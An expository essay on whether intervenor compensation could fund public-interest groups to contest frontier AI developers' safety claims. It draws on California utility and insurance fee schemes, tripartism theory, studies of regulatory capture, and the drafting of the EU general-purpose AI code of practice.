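# Where paid public-interest participants could take part in frontier AI governance

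## What intervenor compensation is and why it might matter for AI oversight

Intervenor compensation reimburses participants in a regulatory proceeding for their reasonable costs, usually after the decision and at the regulated companies' expense. Some American utility regulators use it so that consumer and public-interest groups can afford lawyers and expert witnesses when, for example, an electricity company asks for higher prices. Almost 20 US states have authorised such programmes, though not all have used that authority, according to the Environmental Defense Fund's *Intervenor compensation* (2025).

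Intervenor compensation could carry over to frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. These companies make safety claims about their models and hold most of the evidence for those claims, and checking that evidence takes specialists whom many outside groups could not afford. Funding would solve only part of this problem, because a public-interest group paid to contest a developer's safety claims would also need a procedure in which to do so. A utility customers' group has one, because the utility must bring its request to a commission that hears other parties and then issues a decision. For AI, how a group could contest safety claims depends on the forum, meaning any procedure in which someone decides on a rule, standard, permission or finding about AI developers.

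### How California pays an intervenor

California's scheme sits in sections 1801 to 1812 of the California Public Utilities Code, *Intervenor's Fees And Expenses* (2010). It covers formal proceedings on electric, gas, water and telephone utilities before the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). The California Public Utilities Code's current section 1804, which legislators amended in 2016, also admits eligible local government entities, and its deadlines match those of the 2010 text. Take a consumer group that wants to oppose an electric utility's request to raise its rates:

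1. The group files a notice of intent to claim compensation within 30 days after the prehearing conference, an early meeting on how the case will run. The notice describes the work the group plans and gives an itemised estimate of what it expects to claim.
2. The group shows "significant financial hardship", either in the notice or later in its claim. It can show that it cannot afford to take part without undue hardship, or that each member's economic interest is small beside the cost of taking part.
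3. If the notice included the hardship showing, the administrative law judge, who manages the case, issues a preliminary ruling on eligibility within 30 days. The ruling may warn the group that it is duplicating another party's work or expecting too much money. A finding of hardship creates a presumption of eligibility in other proceedings that begin within a year, but it does not guarantee payment.
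4. The group takes part at its own expense, and the commission issues its final decision.
5. Within 60 days of that decision the group files a claim, with a detailed account of its services and spending and of what it contributed. Commission staff and the other parties, the utility included, have 30 days to respond, and the commission may audit the group's books.
6. The commission rules on the claim within 75 days of its filing, or within 50 days of an audit report if that is later. If it finds a substantial contribution, it must describe the contribution and set the amount, which cannot exceed market rates for comparable work.
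7. The utility pays within 30 days. The commission then lets it raise its rates by the same amount, dollar for dollar, so that it recovers the whole award within a year.

A group that files its claim on the last permitted day may wait 165 days after the final decision for its money, even without an audit, and by then it has carried the cost of the whole case. CPUC rules ease this a little by letting a group claim once a decision resolves an issue to which it believes it contributed. A group that is eligible in one phase of a proceeding also stays eligible in later ones.

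The substantial contribution requirement matters most for anyone who wants to copy the scheme. Under section 1802, a group meets it if its presentation substantially assisted the commission because the decision adopted at least part of one of the group's factual claims, legal arguments or specific recommendations. The commission can award all the reasonable costs of an argument it adopted only in part. A group can also earn full payment for work that supplements another party's case, including the commission staff's. As the statute is worded, though, a group earns nothing if the decision adopts none of its points, however well it argued them. The test also works only if the commission explains its decision well enough for a reader to see whose arguments it adopted. If an agency published a final text without reasons, a claimant would have little evidence of its contribution.

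The utility recovers the compensation through its rates, so each customer ultimately pays a tiny amount for a representative whom none of them would have hired alone. No commission sets an AI developer's prices, so this step has no direct counterpart in AI. The nearest substitute would be an assessment, a charge on regulated companies that pays for their regulator.

The Environmental Defense Fund concluded from interviews and case studies that intervenor compensation improves the evidence before commissions and brings out perspectives they might otherwise miss. It also reported that financial and procedural barriers remain significant for many poorer communities. The fund is an advocacy group that favours these programmes, and interviews are weaker evidence than a comparison of decisions in similar cases with and without paid intervenors would be.

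### Tripartism

The California statute is a payment rule. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite 1992) makes a broader argument for giving outside groups a role in regulation. Regulators who deal with the same firms repeatedly can build cooperation with them, which is cheaper and more flexible than enforcing every rule to the letter. But the same closeness encourages capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates. Agencies can guard against capture by rotating their inspectors or narrowing their discretion, but both remedies also make cooperation harder.

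Their solution is tripartism, which makes a public-interest group a third player beside the regulator and the company. The group and all its members get access to all the information the regulator has. The group also gets a seat in negotiations between the regulator and the company, and the same standing as the regulator to sue or prosecute under the statute. Their simplest example is workplace safety, where an elected union representative accompanies the government inspector, asks questions at the closing meeting and receives the report. If the inspector fails to act on a violation, the representative can take the enforcement action instead.

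Ayres and Braithwaite explain the effect on capture with a game that they adapt from the work of John Scholz. A factory and a pollution agency can each cooperate or refuse to. If both cooperate, the factory removes 100 tons of sulphur at a cost of $2 million. If the factory cheats and the agency stays lenient, the factory removes only 50 tons and spends $1 million. Strict enforcement against a cheating factory yields 75 tons and costs the factory $3 million, and where the two meet repeatedly, the prospect of that outcome can keep the factory honest. Capture changes what the agency wants. With both sides' payoffs converted into money, the captured agency's payoff becomes

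α × (the firm's payoff) + (1 − α) × (the agency's original payoff),

where α runs from 0, an independent agency, to 1, an agency that wants exactly what the firm wants. Above some value of α the agency prefers to stay lenient even with a cheat, and the threat of enforcement disappears.

If N groups can also enforce the law in court, capturing the agency is no longer enough, because any uncaptured group can still bring the case. If the agency and each group cost the same amount L to win over, the firm's bill rises from L to (N + 1)L, while its gain from cheating stays the same. For example, if L is $2 million and cheating is worth $5 million, the firm profits from capturing the agency alone but loses money if it must also capture two groups, which brings the bill to $6 million. Ayres and Braithwaite add that some activists can't be bought, which makes the firm's position worse than the formula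 suggests. However, they do not want α to be zero, because an agency that gives some weight to a firm's costs will not insist on a redundant filter after the firm has found a better way to cut its pollution.

The groups can also betray the public they represent. A second watchdog would itself need watching, so Ayres and Braithwaite make the group replaceable. They borrow from the economics of contestable markets, in which even a few sellers keep prices low if a newcomer could easily enter. Groups compete for the seat, and rivals within each group compete to lead it. Every member needs access to the information, because otherwise nobody could tell that the leadership had made a bad bargain. Most members will never read the reports, but the theory needs only enough of them to do so that someone occasionally raises an alarm. A scheme that reserved its money for one permanent organisation would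 lose this check. California's scheme is more open, since any group that meets the statutory definition can file a notice.

Compensation and tripartism overlap only partly. Sections 1801 to 1812 provide money but none of the three powers, so an intervenor's access to evidence has to come from other rules. Ayres and Braithwaite do treat resources as a condition of success. They expect tripartism to fail where the weaker party has no power base and no information base, and they want the state to pay for technically competent consultants. But the (N + 1)L calculation also depends on the power to enforce. A paid group that can only submit comments may make capture more embarrassing, but it cannot take enforcement action when the regulator fails to.

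There are serious doubts about the theory. Groups may prefer a public fight to a workable settlement, and Scholz found in a study of 34 US states that workplace safety enforcement was less effective where labour was more involved. Ayres and Braithwaite reply that Scholz measured involvement by the number of complaints workers filed, that weak enforcement may have caused those complaints, and that groups without a seat in negotiations have good reason to take whatever victories they can. They also cite studies which found that weakness and apathy were more common problems than zeal. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation* raises a more fundamental objection, that interest groups exert influence in subtle and varied ways that Ayres and Braithwaite underrate, so giving them regulatory powers is unlikely to serve the general welfare.

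*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) raises a similar worry about AI policy, arguing that a central AI regulator would become a chokepoint where many interests could lobby. Licensed professionals, for instance, might demand that one of their own review any AI output that competes with their work. Ayres and Braithwaite concede part of this, since they expect the groups that fight for the public interest to be private interest groups more often than not. Paying participants could therefore mean paying lobbyists, unless the eligibility rules exclude those with a commercial stake.

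Ayres and Braithwaite limited their proposal in two ways that matter for AI. They designed tripartism for enforcing existing laws, and thought a single group was too narrow a basis for participation in writing rules. They also said that, without detailed study of the particular institution, tripartism was "not a practical proposal ready for implementation."

### Evidence of capture in AI policy

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that rapid innovation, concentrated resources and a gap in knowledge between companies and regulators make capture more likely in AI. Policymakers who know they lack expertise turn to the people who have it, many of whom work for the dominant companies. This is a reason to look for capture, but it does not show that capture has happened.

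For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with people who were watching the lobbying: current and former congressional staff, researchers, and experts at think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. They did not contact anyone then affiliated with a developer of general-purpose models. They defined capture as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence, so heavy lobbying alone did not count.

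The interviewees most often pointed to agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems and remedies policymakers consider (15 interviews), followed by direct advocacy (13), industry influence on academics (10), and the selective release or withholding of information (9). Most worried more about weak or absent rules than about rules that large companies might use to keep out competitors. Yet most did not think that companies had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI.

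One interviewee, a former congressional staffer, said that companies prefer to argue over technical details, and compared this to disputing the military's statistics with the military. This is directly relevant to compensation because expert fees are among the costs California reimburses. But an expert without the company's data would still be at a disadvantage. Another interviewee feared that treating a political argument as a technical one pushes civil society out of it, and paying for experts could make that worse.

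The interviews show which channels informed observers considered important in early 2024, but not how much any channel changed a policy. The sample was not random, and the interviewer showed people a table of possible mechanisms before asking which ones mattered. Interviewees named 14 different goals for AI regulation, which makes it hard to tell when an outcome has gone against the public interest. New York, California and Illinois now have frontier AI laws, but at the time of the interviews nobody was enforcing rules on general-purpose AI in the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union. The interviews therefore mostly describe a contest over whether to regulate, and contain little about how a regulator behaves under pressure.

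In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, a newer study of written comments to federal agencies, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) found little support for the idea that comments alone let industry control a regulator's information. They collected comments from 40 federal dockets about AI (a docket is an agency's public file on a proposed rule or a request for information). After removing very short submissions and mass mailings, they used language models to extract the sources cited in the remaining 2,664 comments. At equal length, comments from civil society groups contained about 2.3 times as many citations as comments from businesses. The figure was 2.4 for universities and 1.7 for trade associations, which typically represent industry. Businesses also did not stand out for citing their own work.

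Citation counts do not measure influence, and a company with unpublished test results may have less need to cite anything. Tran and colleagues also report an analysis by Love of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text, so an agency's mention of a group's comment would be poor proof of a substantial contribution. Still, Tran and colleagues' study weakens the argument that public-interest groups need compensation to get evidence in front of regulators. Some clearly can do so without it, at least when the evidence is public and the task is to write a comment. Groups that could not afford even that are missing from the data. The case for payment is probably stronger for costlier work, such as having specialists examine a developer's own test results and defend their findings against the developer's reply. People disagree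 about whether that work calls for a fully adversarial proceeding, in which opposing parties test each other's evidence before a neutral decision-maker.

There appears to be no published proposal to pay intervenors in AI oversight, though one may exist somewhere less visible. Wei and colleagues come close when they recommend independent funding and suggest "consumer empowerment programs" to help people take part in AI policy, but they do not work out a payment rule. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pool resources in an AI Assessment Fund, which would pay for independent evaluations of their models. The fund would pay evaluators, who test a model and report the result, but not intervenors, who argue in a proceeding about what a regulator should decide. The case for paying intervenors therefore extends tripartism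 and utility practice to an industry where nobody seems to have tried paying them.

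## How to tell whether a forum can support paid participation

California's substantial contribution test requires someone to match parts of the decision to parts of a group's work before the group is paid. This suggests that paid participation needs something close to a trial. If a forum never reaches a decision, a group has nothing to contribute to. A group also needs party status and access to the company's evidence, or it will have little to offer beyond general concerns. Without written reasons, nobody could tell which parts of the decision drew on the group's work. If this argument is right, many of the forums where people now write rules for AI developers are unsuitable for paid participation, even with a large budget.

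Regulators in California and Canada have paid participants for work in rulemakings, workshops and cases that ended without a ruling, so paid participation doesn't require a trial. But the regulators have still needed a defined proceeding, a record of who submitted what, and someone to charge for the payments.

### Rate cases and the 1984 law

In *Consumers Lobby Against Monopolies v. Public Utilities Com* (1979), the Supreme Court of California ruled on two claims for fees from cases against Pacific Telephone and Telegraph. David Wilner, who was not a lawyer and was the only member of his consumer lobby, alleged that Pacific was failing to charge business customers for removing and replacing equipment, which left other customers bearing several million dollars of the cost. The commission's staff told him they had too few people to investigate, so he filed a complaint, and Pacific settled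 by putting $400,000 towards a public benefit.

The other claimant was Toward Utility Rate Normalization (TURN), a consumer group now called The Utility Reform Network, which had worked on a long rate case. TURN alone questioned whether Pacific's monitoring of some customers' calls was constitutional, and the commission agreed that it had constitutional flaws. TURN also helped defeat charges on a basic "lifeline" service, after which Pacific had to return about $1.09 million to customers.

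The court allowed the commission to pay Wilner but not TURN. It treated Wilner's complaint as quasi-judicial because it concerned past conduct and had two identifiable sides. The settlement had also created a fund, and under the common fund doctrine a person whose legal work creates a fund for others can recover part of the cost of that work from it. The court treated rate-making as quasi-legislative because the commission set a rule for the future by combining many views into one public interest, often with no clear winner. Justice Mosk wrote that isolating each intervener's contribution was "likely to be impossible", and that requiring the commission even to try would add to its burden. He left the Legislature to decide whether customers should pay for such work.

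The facts fit this reasoning poorly. TURN's contribution was unusually easy to isolate, because it alone had raised the monitoring issue and the commission had agreed with it in writing. Wilner's complaint never reached a formal hearing, yet he and his attorneys eventually received $29,550, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Final Opinion* (1981). Justice Newman, joined by two colleagues in a partial dissent, pointed out that many adjudications also have numerous participants and no clear winner. He would have distinguished proceedings that an agency must decide on a formal record from those it need not. Three other justices would have refused payment in both cases, so Mosk was the only member of the court who agreed with the result in both.

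A 1978 federal law already entitled consumers to recover fees in some electricity cases if they had "substantially contributed" to a position that the regulator approved, and California took its test from that law. In 1981 the commission changed its mind about its own powers and decided that it could pay participants in quasi-legislative proceedings too. It adopted general rules for doing so in 1983. As the California Court of Appeal recounted in *New Cingular Wireless PCS, LLC v. Public Utilities Commission* (2016), a group of utilities challenged these rules as contrary to the 1979 judgment, and the Legislature passed the 1984 law while their case was pending. The Supreme Court of California then dismissed the challenge as moot because the Legislature had supplied the missing authority.

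California abolished the distinction between the two kinds of proceeding in two steps, although the Goodin Macbride Administrative Law Blog's *Court of Appeal Again Rejects CPUC Intervenor Compensation Award* (2018) credits the 1984 law with the change. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Interim Opinion Revising the Intervenor Compensation Program and Inviting Legislative Amendment Proposals* (1998) explains that the 1984 law covered only participation meant to modify or influence a rate. This reversed the result for groups in TURN's position but left out rulemakings with no effect on rates. In 1992, legislators extended the scheme to any formal proceeding on electric, gas, water and telephone utilities, and to settlement talks and similar procedures that the commission sponsors in place of formal ones.

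The extension came about because the California Public Utilities Commission was replacing formal hearings with workshops and negotiations, which left fewer formal decisions in which it could adopt a group's position. A state audit had also found that uncertainty about payment was deterring groups from taking part. The commission now treats payment for rulemaking as routine. In May 2025, a commissioner's proposed decision, *Decision Granting Compensation to The Utility Reform Network for Substantial Contribution*, recommended paying the group $169,908.25 for work in a rulemaking on a telephone subsidy programme. The commission had labelled that case quasi-legislative.

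The commission has spent four decades doing what Mosk thought was probably impossible, partly by accepting that the match between work and decision will be loose. When it wrote its first rules in 1980, it observed that intense cross-examination of one key witness could contribute more than a party's whole affirmative case. I don't think this means that every agency could pay people who comment on every draft rule.

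A rulemaking before the California commission has parties, filed documents and a written decision, even when it has no evidentiary hearings. In one such rulemaking, the 1998 review of the compensation programme, a trade association that had never become a party sent in comments. The commission considered them but put them in the correspondence file, because only a party could file a pleading.

### Cases that end without a decision on the merits

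In June 2011 the commission opened an investigation of AT&T's plan to buy its competitor T-Mobile USA. It had a few months to build a record and send comments to the Federal Communications Commission, which was reviewing the merger. TURN argued that the merger would seriously harm competition in California, and the Center for Accessible Technology (CforAT) took part on behalf of customers with disabilities.

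TURN won several procedural points early. AT&T objected that the commission had no authority over wireless carriers, but the commission continued with the case. It also put the case in a category with stricter limits on private contact between companies and decision-makers, as TURN had urged. After disputes over access, the parties obtained thousands of pages of confidential data, including a financial model of the merger, under a protective order. TURN's economist, Trevor Roycroft, filed a detailed affidavit that August.

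AT&T and the owner of T-Mobile called off the merger in November 2011, and in August 2012 the commission dismissed the case as moot without ruling on whether the merger would have harmed Californians. But the dismissal order affirmed all the earlier procedural rulings and invited claims for compensation. The commission later awarded $255,944.03 to TURN and $20,286.42 to CforAT. It based the awards on charts where each group had listed its contributions beside the rulings that reflected them, seven for TURN and one for CforAT, and it accepted every proposed finding.

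New Cingular Wireless and other AT&T companies asked the California Court of Appeal to overturn the awards, arguing that a substantial contribution required a decision on the merits. The court rejected that argument in 2016. The statute expressly covers procedural recommendations, and the court held that an interim ruling counts if the commission makes it part of the final resolution of the case. The court also noted that the commission had paid for work in unfinished cases since 1981, when the Environmental Defense Fund claimed its costs after several utilities withdrew their application for a coal plant just before the hearing.

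The court still vacated the awards because the commission had justified them too broadly. The commission had claimed that the statute's aim of encouraging participation conflicted with its definition of a substantial contribution, and should override it. The judges saw no conflict and warned that this reasoning would let an agency use almost any statement of purpose to override the specific limits that follow it. One such limit in this statute was that a group whose procedural recommendation was adopted was entitled only to the cost of preparing and presenting that recommendation.

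The commission then awarded the same sums again, reasoning that the groups' positions would have influenced a decision on the merits if there had been one. In *New Cingular Wireless PCS, LLC v. Public Utilities Commission* (2018), the California Court of Appeal vacated the awards a second time. It held that paid work must be traceable to an actual order or decision, because that link is the statute's measure of whether the advocacy succeeded. If the commission could not match hours to rulings precisely, it had to discount the claim. The judges accepted that this rule might seem unfair to the groups but said only the Legislature could change it. The commission could still treat a small procedural victory as a substantial contribution if it had a major effect on the case.

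Under these rulings, the most expensive work carries the greatest risk of going unpaid. Roycroft's affidavit addressed the merger's effects on competition, which the commission never ruled on, while many of the rulings TURN could cite concerned jurisdiction, schedules and access to documents. TURN and CforAT replied that they could not have done most of their work without those procedural rulings, but the court did not accept this as a reason to pay for all of it.

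A company can also cause the loss by withdrawing. If an AI developer expected to be refused a licence, it could withdraw its application, leaving the group that had hired specialists to examine its model with most of the bill. This could happen even if the group's analysis was the reason for the withdrawal. The commission's 1983 rules dealt with this problem by letting a participant that got what it wanted without an order claim its costs if it clearly established that its participation had caused the result. In the 2018 judgment, the court found that legislators had been unwilling to go as far as the commission's earlier, more equitable approach. Anyone drafting a scheme for AI would have to decide expressly whether participants can recover their costs when a company withdraws.

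### Paying for useful information

Proposition 103, a 1988 California ballot measure, lets consumer representatives claim fees for taking part in proceedings before the state's Insurance Commissioner. They can qualify whether or not the commissioner adopts their position. The California Code of Regulations' *Rules of Practice & Procedures for Rate Proceedings*, as published by the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog, allow awards for contributions to a regulation as well as to a decision or order. The participant must have presented issues, evidence or arguments distinct from those that the department's staff and other parties emphasised, and these must have given the commissioner more relevant, credible and non-frivolous information than would otherwise have been available.

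Outside a rate hearing, a group that wants payment must still file a petition to participate, with an itemised budget, and the insurance department rules on it within 15 days. People who do not want payment can comment without a petition. Afterwards the group submits time records in units of five or six minutes and cites the documents that show its contribution, and the commissioner has 90 days to issue a written decision on the award. Groups that represent regulated companies cannot claim payment. The 2016 New Cingular judgment cites a 2009 ruling that upheld the department's payments in cases that settled without a hearing on the merits. The scheme can therefore work without a hearing, but it needs a registered participant, a file of evidence and a reasoned award.

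Who pays is less clear when the result is a regulation. An insurer that has applied for a new rate pays the award within 30 days and recovers it through its rates within two years. A regulation has no applicant, and the insurance rules have no equivalent provision for who pays in that case.

Canada's telecommunications regulator, the Canadian Radio-television and Telecommunications Commission (CRTC), also makes payment depend on a participant's usefulness. The Canadian Telecommunications Association's *Reply CRTC 2025 94 Funding public interest participation* (2025) quotes its criteria. A claimant must have an interest in the proceeding or represent someone who does, must have contributed to a better understanding of the issues, and must have participated responsibly. The CRTC has statutory power to decide who pays, who receives the money and how much (CRTC 2010). It does not fund participants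 itself but normally orders telecom companies to pay them (CRTC 2018). Companies can respond to a claim, as the telephone company Northwestel and an association of competing network operators did in a case about services in the Far North (CRTC 2024).

The CRTC (2007) credited the written and oral evidence of the economist Dr. Trevor Roycroft for improving its overall understanding of price caps, and it did not have to identify a ruling that adopted his views. Apparently the same economist later gave evidence for TURN in the merger case. Under California's utility test, his 2011 affidavit could earn payment only to the extent that the commission could connect it to an order.

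A test based on information suits a rulemaking or other forum where many people contribute to one text, or where a case may end early. Its weakness is that regulators judge whether they have learned something, and a company that has to pay will find that harder to dispute than a claim that the decision adopted a particular argument. A regulator could also favour groups it finds agreeable. In 1998 the California Public Utilities Commission refused to go further and pay for all good-faith participation, because the standard would then no longer have controlled spending. The insurance and Canadian tests don't go that far, but neither measures whether the final rule was any better.

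### Six questions to ask of a forum

A forum could record everyone's contributions well and still give outsiders no real chance to challenge a company. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, argue that such challenges are essential because people disagree about what the public interest requires of AI. Consultations that aim for consensus can hide that some groups are missing, and a company that runs its own consultation controls the agenda. Cohen and Suzor name three conditions for effective challenge: groups must be able to organise, power must be divided among bodies that check one another, and the public must have independent sources of information.

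Their argument is mainly about decisions inside companies, and it rests on democratic theory and examples more than on measured results. They also warn that official channels can absorb activists' energy without changing anything, which is a cost of funding participation in a weak forum. Taken together with the fee cases, their conditions suggest six questions:

1. Is there an identifiable decision? It may be a rule, a permission, a finding or an interim ruling, but someone must be responsible for it and it must have a date. A series of meetings that leaves everyone better informed is not enough.
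2. Can outsiders become parties? A right to send comments is weaker than party status, which brings rights to submit evidence and answer other people's. The insurance scheme's registered participants show that there are useful arrangements in between.
3. Can they see and answer the evidence? TURN could analyse the merger because a protective order gave it access to AT&T's confidential data. For AI, the equivalent would be access to a developer's unpublished test results. Without it, a paid expert would mostly be working from public evidence.
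4. Must the decision-maker give reasons on a record? In the rate case behind the 1979 judgment, the commission changed an order in a closed session, and TURN was the only party to challenge this formally. The commission later conceded that the change was illegal. A record makes it harder to decide a case on grounds that the parties never had a chance to answer.
5. Is there review? Some court or independent body should be able to correct the decision. The 1979 judgment noted that the commission's own staff could not ask for a rehearing or go to court, so an intervenor may be the only participant able to appeal on customers' behalf. Defending a good decision also costs money. In *Southern California Edison Co. v. Public Utilities Commission* (2004), the court upheld an award for that work.
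6. Is there a payer? The rule must identify who owes the money, including when there is no applicant or the applicant gives up.

The last question has caused trouble even in California. When Sacramento Natural Gas Storage went bankrupt, a neighbourhood association received only a fraction of its award. Section 1807 of the California Public Utilities Code now lets the commission cover such shortfalls by raising the fees it collects. The Goodin Macbride Administrative Law Blog describes another case, in which about 500 customers of a small water company had to pay an award of $76,484.46, or roughly $153 each, to an intervenor whose position most of them opposed. The commission has also tried to require companies applying for a utility certificate to post a bond. Critics objected that the statute requires only public utilities to pay, and that an unsuccessful applicant never becomes one.

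AI developers with revenue above $500 million could easily afford awards of this size, so their ability to pay matters less than who is legally responsible for paying. In 1998 the commission decided to spread the cost of awards in quasi-legislative proceedings more broadly among the participating utilities. An AI regulator could similarly charge an assessment to all large frontier developers, so that awards would not depend on a single applicant that might withdraw or go bankrupt.

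A forum can do well on all six questions and still deal with the wrong subject. A consumer group in California could in principle claim compensation for contesting the terms on which an electric utility supplies an AI company's data centre, because that is a utility matter. The group might face a well-funded AI or cloud company, get access to evidence and receive a reasoned decision. But the utilities commission would decide who pays for power lines and electricity, and would have no reason to examine whether the company's models were safe.

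### What payment in advance can replace

Paying participants after the event requires an identifiable decision or other official action, a record of each participant's work, a payer, and some form of registration so that the regulator knows who may claim. California's utility test also requires written reasons for the action. Under a test based on information, a reasoned decision on the award can partly replace those reasons, provided the record shows what the regulator would have lacked without the participant.

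A regulator could calculate and pay an award for a helpful comment on a public draft without granting the commenter full party status, access to confidential evidence or a right of appeal. But these rights determine what paid participants can accomplish. A group needs to see a developer's tests to find mistakes in them, and if the regulator ignores a mistake the group finds, the group has little recourse unless it can appeal.

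A funder that pays in advance does not have to link the money to a result. It agrees a budget and a set of tasks with the group, then checks whether the group has done them. This would suit a forum that negotiates a text with many authors and publishes no reasons, and it would protect a group from the loss that TURN and CforAT faced when the merger collapsed. The California Public Utilities Commission proposed a similar arrangement in 1998. If legislators authorised it, intervenors could choose to commit to a budget and receive periodic payments for work on issues that the commission had identified.

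Paying groups in advance weakens their incentive to be useful, because a group with a grant keeps its money even if it persuades nobody. The funder therefore has to judge quality before the work begins, when it has less to go on, and if the funder is also the regulator, it may prefer groups that are unlikely to embarrass it. Even with advance payment, someone has to provide the money, and only a change in the forum's own rules can guarantee that the group is admitted and shown the evidence.

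## Drafting the EU code of practice for general-purpose AI

Between September 2024 and July 2025, nearly 1,000 participants helped draft the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary document that AI companies can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The process paid neither these participants nor the independent experts who wrote the text. Money would have helped public-interest groups, which often had only one or two people to follow the whole process, but they would have needed it in advance. A scheme like California's, which pays for proven contributions, would have had almost no evidence on which to base payments, because the drafters do not appear to have published any account of whose comments changed the text.

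### From the call for participants to the final text

The AI Act gives every provider of a general-purpose AI model some duties, such as documenting the model and having a copyright policy. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations. It describes these duties in a few lines, and the code spells out what a company should do to meet them.

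Signing the code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission focuses its enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the code. Providers that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the AI Act, and may face more requests for information.

Article 56 of the Act tells the AI Office, a part of the Commission, to encourage and facilitate the drafting of codes of practice, but it gives outsiders a weak position. In the text reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the AI Office may invite all model providers to take part, while civil society groups, academics and others "may support the process". The AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, must aim for a code that takes due account of the interests of everyone affected, but no group has a right to take part or to receive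 a reply.

The AI Office accepted applications for less than four weeks, from 30 July to 25 August 2024. Its *Call for Expression of Interest* required civil society groups to be present in the EU, show a legitimate interest and represent the people the code would affect. Groups that represented only themselves were to work through a group that represented others. Academics and other independent experts took part as individuals and needed relevant expertise but no EU presence.

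The participants formed a plenary with four working groups. One dealt with transparency and copyright, and the other three with how to identify and assess systemic risk, how to reduce it, and how companies should manage it internally. The AI Office appointed independent experts to chair the groups and write the drafts. Those who wrote the safety and security chapter included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament.

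In each round the chairs released a draft, the working groups met online to discuss it, and participants could comment in the meeting or in writing within two weeks. The chairs also met the model providers in separate workshops, then rewrote the text. The timetable in the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* puts the first provider workshop on 23 October 2024, before the first draft came out in November. The chairs also had more than 430 responses to a public consultation to work from. They published the second draft on 19 December 2024 and the third on 11 March 2025, and by the last week of March the providers were in their fourth round of workshops.

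The Act required a finished code by 2 May 2025. Andrews, in *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*, reported that the final version came out on 10 July, three weeks before the providers' legal duties took effect on 2 August. The Commission and the AI Board endorsed it just before that date, according to *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* by Partnership on AI, one of the participants.

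Only outside contractors were paid for their work on the process: the consultancies Wavestone and Intellera, and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank.

| Who | Their part in the drafting | Did the process pay them? |
|---|---|---|
| 13 chairs and vice-chairs | Wrote the drafts, led the working groups, met the providers | No |
| Wavestone, Intellera and CEPS | Organised meetings, collected questions, helped to process comments | Yes, under a Commission contract |
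| Model providers | Working groups, written comments and provider workshops | No, but companies could assign salaried staff |
| Civil society groups, academics and others | Working groups and written comments, with one civil society workshop after the third draft | No |

The unpaid chairs had to be available every week for about eight months, with periods of intensive work, and to have no financial interest that could affect their independence. These terms probably suit people whose university or institute keeps paying their salary. A public-interest group with a small staff also had difficulty sparing time for unpaid work, and the AI Office had no budget line to pay for that time.

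### The dispute over access

At the end of April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, published *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation of the drafting. They interviewed insiders and analysed lobbying papers from Google, Microsoft and Meta, some of them confidential.

The investigators reported that more than 1,000 stakeholders had applied and that the AI Office had approved nearly 400 organisations. About 350 of these had no access to the provider workshops. A reported list of the companies invited to those workshops included 15 from the United States, nearly half the total. The AI Office had promised to share information about the discussions with everyone, for example through minutes, but the investigators' sources said participants never received any.

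The meetings open to everyone allowed little discussion. Participants submitted questions beforehand through an app, others voted on them, and the AI Office normally considered the top ten. According to Dinah van der Geest of the human rights group Article 19, participants had no chat function and could respond to a speaker only with emojis. The European Writers' Council asked for a list of individual participants to help it find allies but never got one, and its secretary general began writing down the names she saw on the screen. Civil society groups did not have their own workshop until after the third draft, when officials told them that only minor changes were still possible.

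These accounts come from campaigners and people who agreed to talk to them. The investigators did not say how many interviews they held, and several sources were anonymous. They obtained a selection of company papers, looked more for requests that had succeeded than for those that had failed, and published before the final text was out. Google told the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders heavily outnumbered model developers, which was true of the plenary.

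The main complaint doesn't depend on anonymous sources, because the AI Office announced the separate workshops in its own call. Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the Commission later denied that technology companies had more access than others. That denial is hard to reconcile with the call. A better defence would be that providers needed extra meetings because they would have to carry out the measures and knew which ones were feasible. This would justify the workshops, but not withholding the minutes.

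Some participants took a more favourable view. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told the investigators that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, because the AI Office had included civil society, which the Act did not require, and had given the providers direct access. But the European Writers' Council complained to the responsible commissioner that the procedure was rushed, and participants sometimes had to apply for a speaking slot before they had seen the document to be discussed. The third draft arrived nearly a month late and without notice. The chairs' statement on the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* set a deadline of 30 March for written comments, which gave participants 19 days. The AI Office also expected "highly technical" submissions and chose chairs who could understand them, so a group without a technical specialist was at a disadvantage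 however many meetings it attended.

Companies got their way partly because they could refuse to sign the code, not just because they attended workshops. A voluntary code that no major developer signed would have been worthless. Meta's top lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes. The US mission to the EU added diplomatic pressure by writing to the Commission to object to the code, according to Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*.

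In June 2025 the two campaign groups took a separate complaint about conflicts of interest among the contractors to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. Wavestone had helped Microsoft deploy its Copilot assistant in French companies and received a Microsoft partner award in 2024, while it was supporting the AI Office. Intellera belonged to Accenture, which sells generative AI services and works with several model providers. CEPS's corporate members included Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Kroet noted that the Commission's tender terms excluded contractors whose conflicting interests might harm the work.

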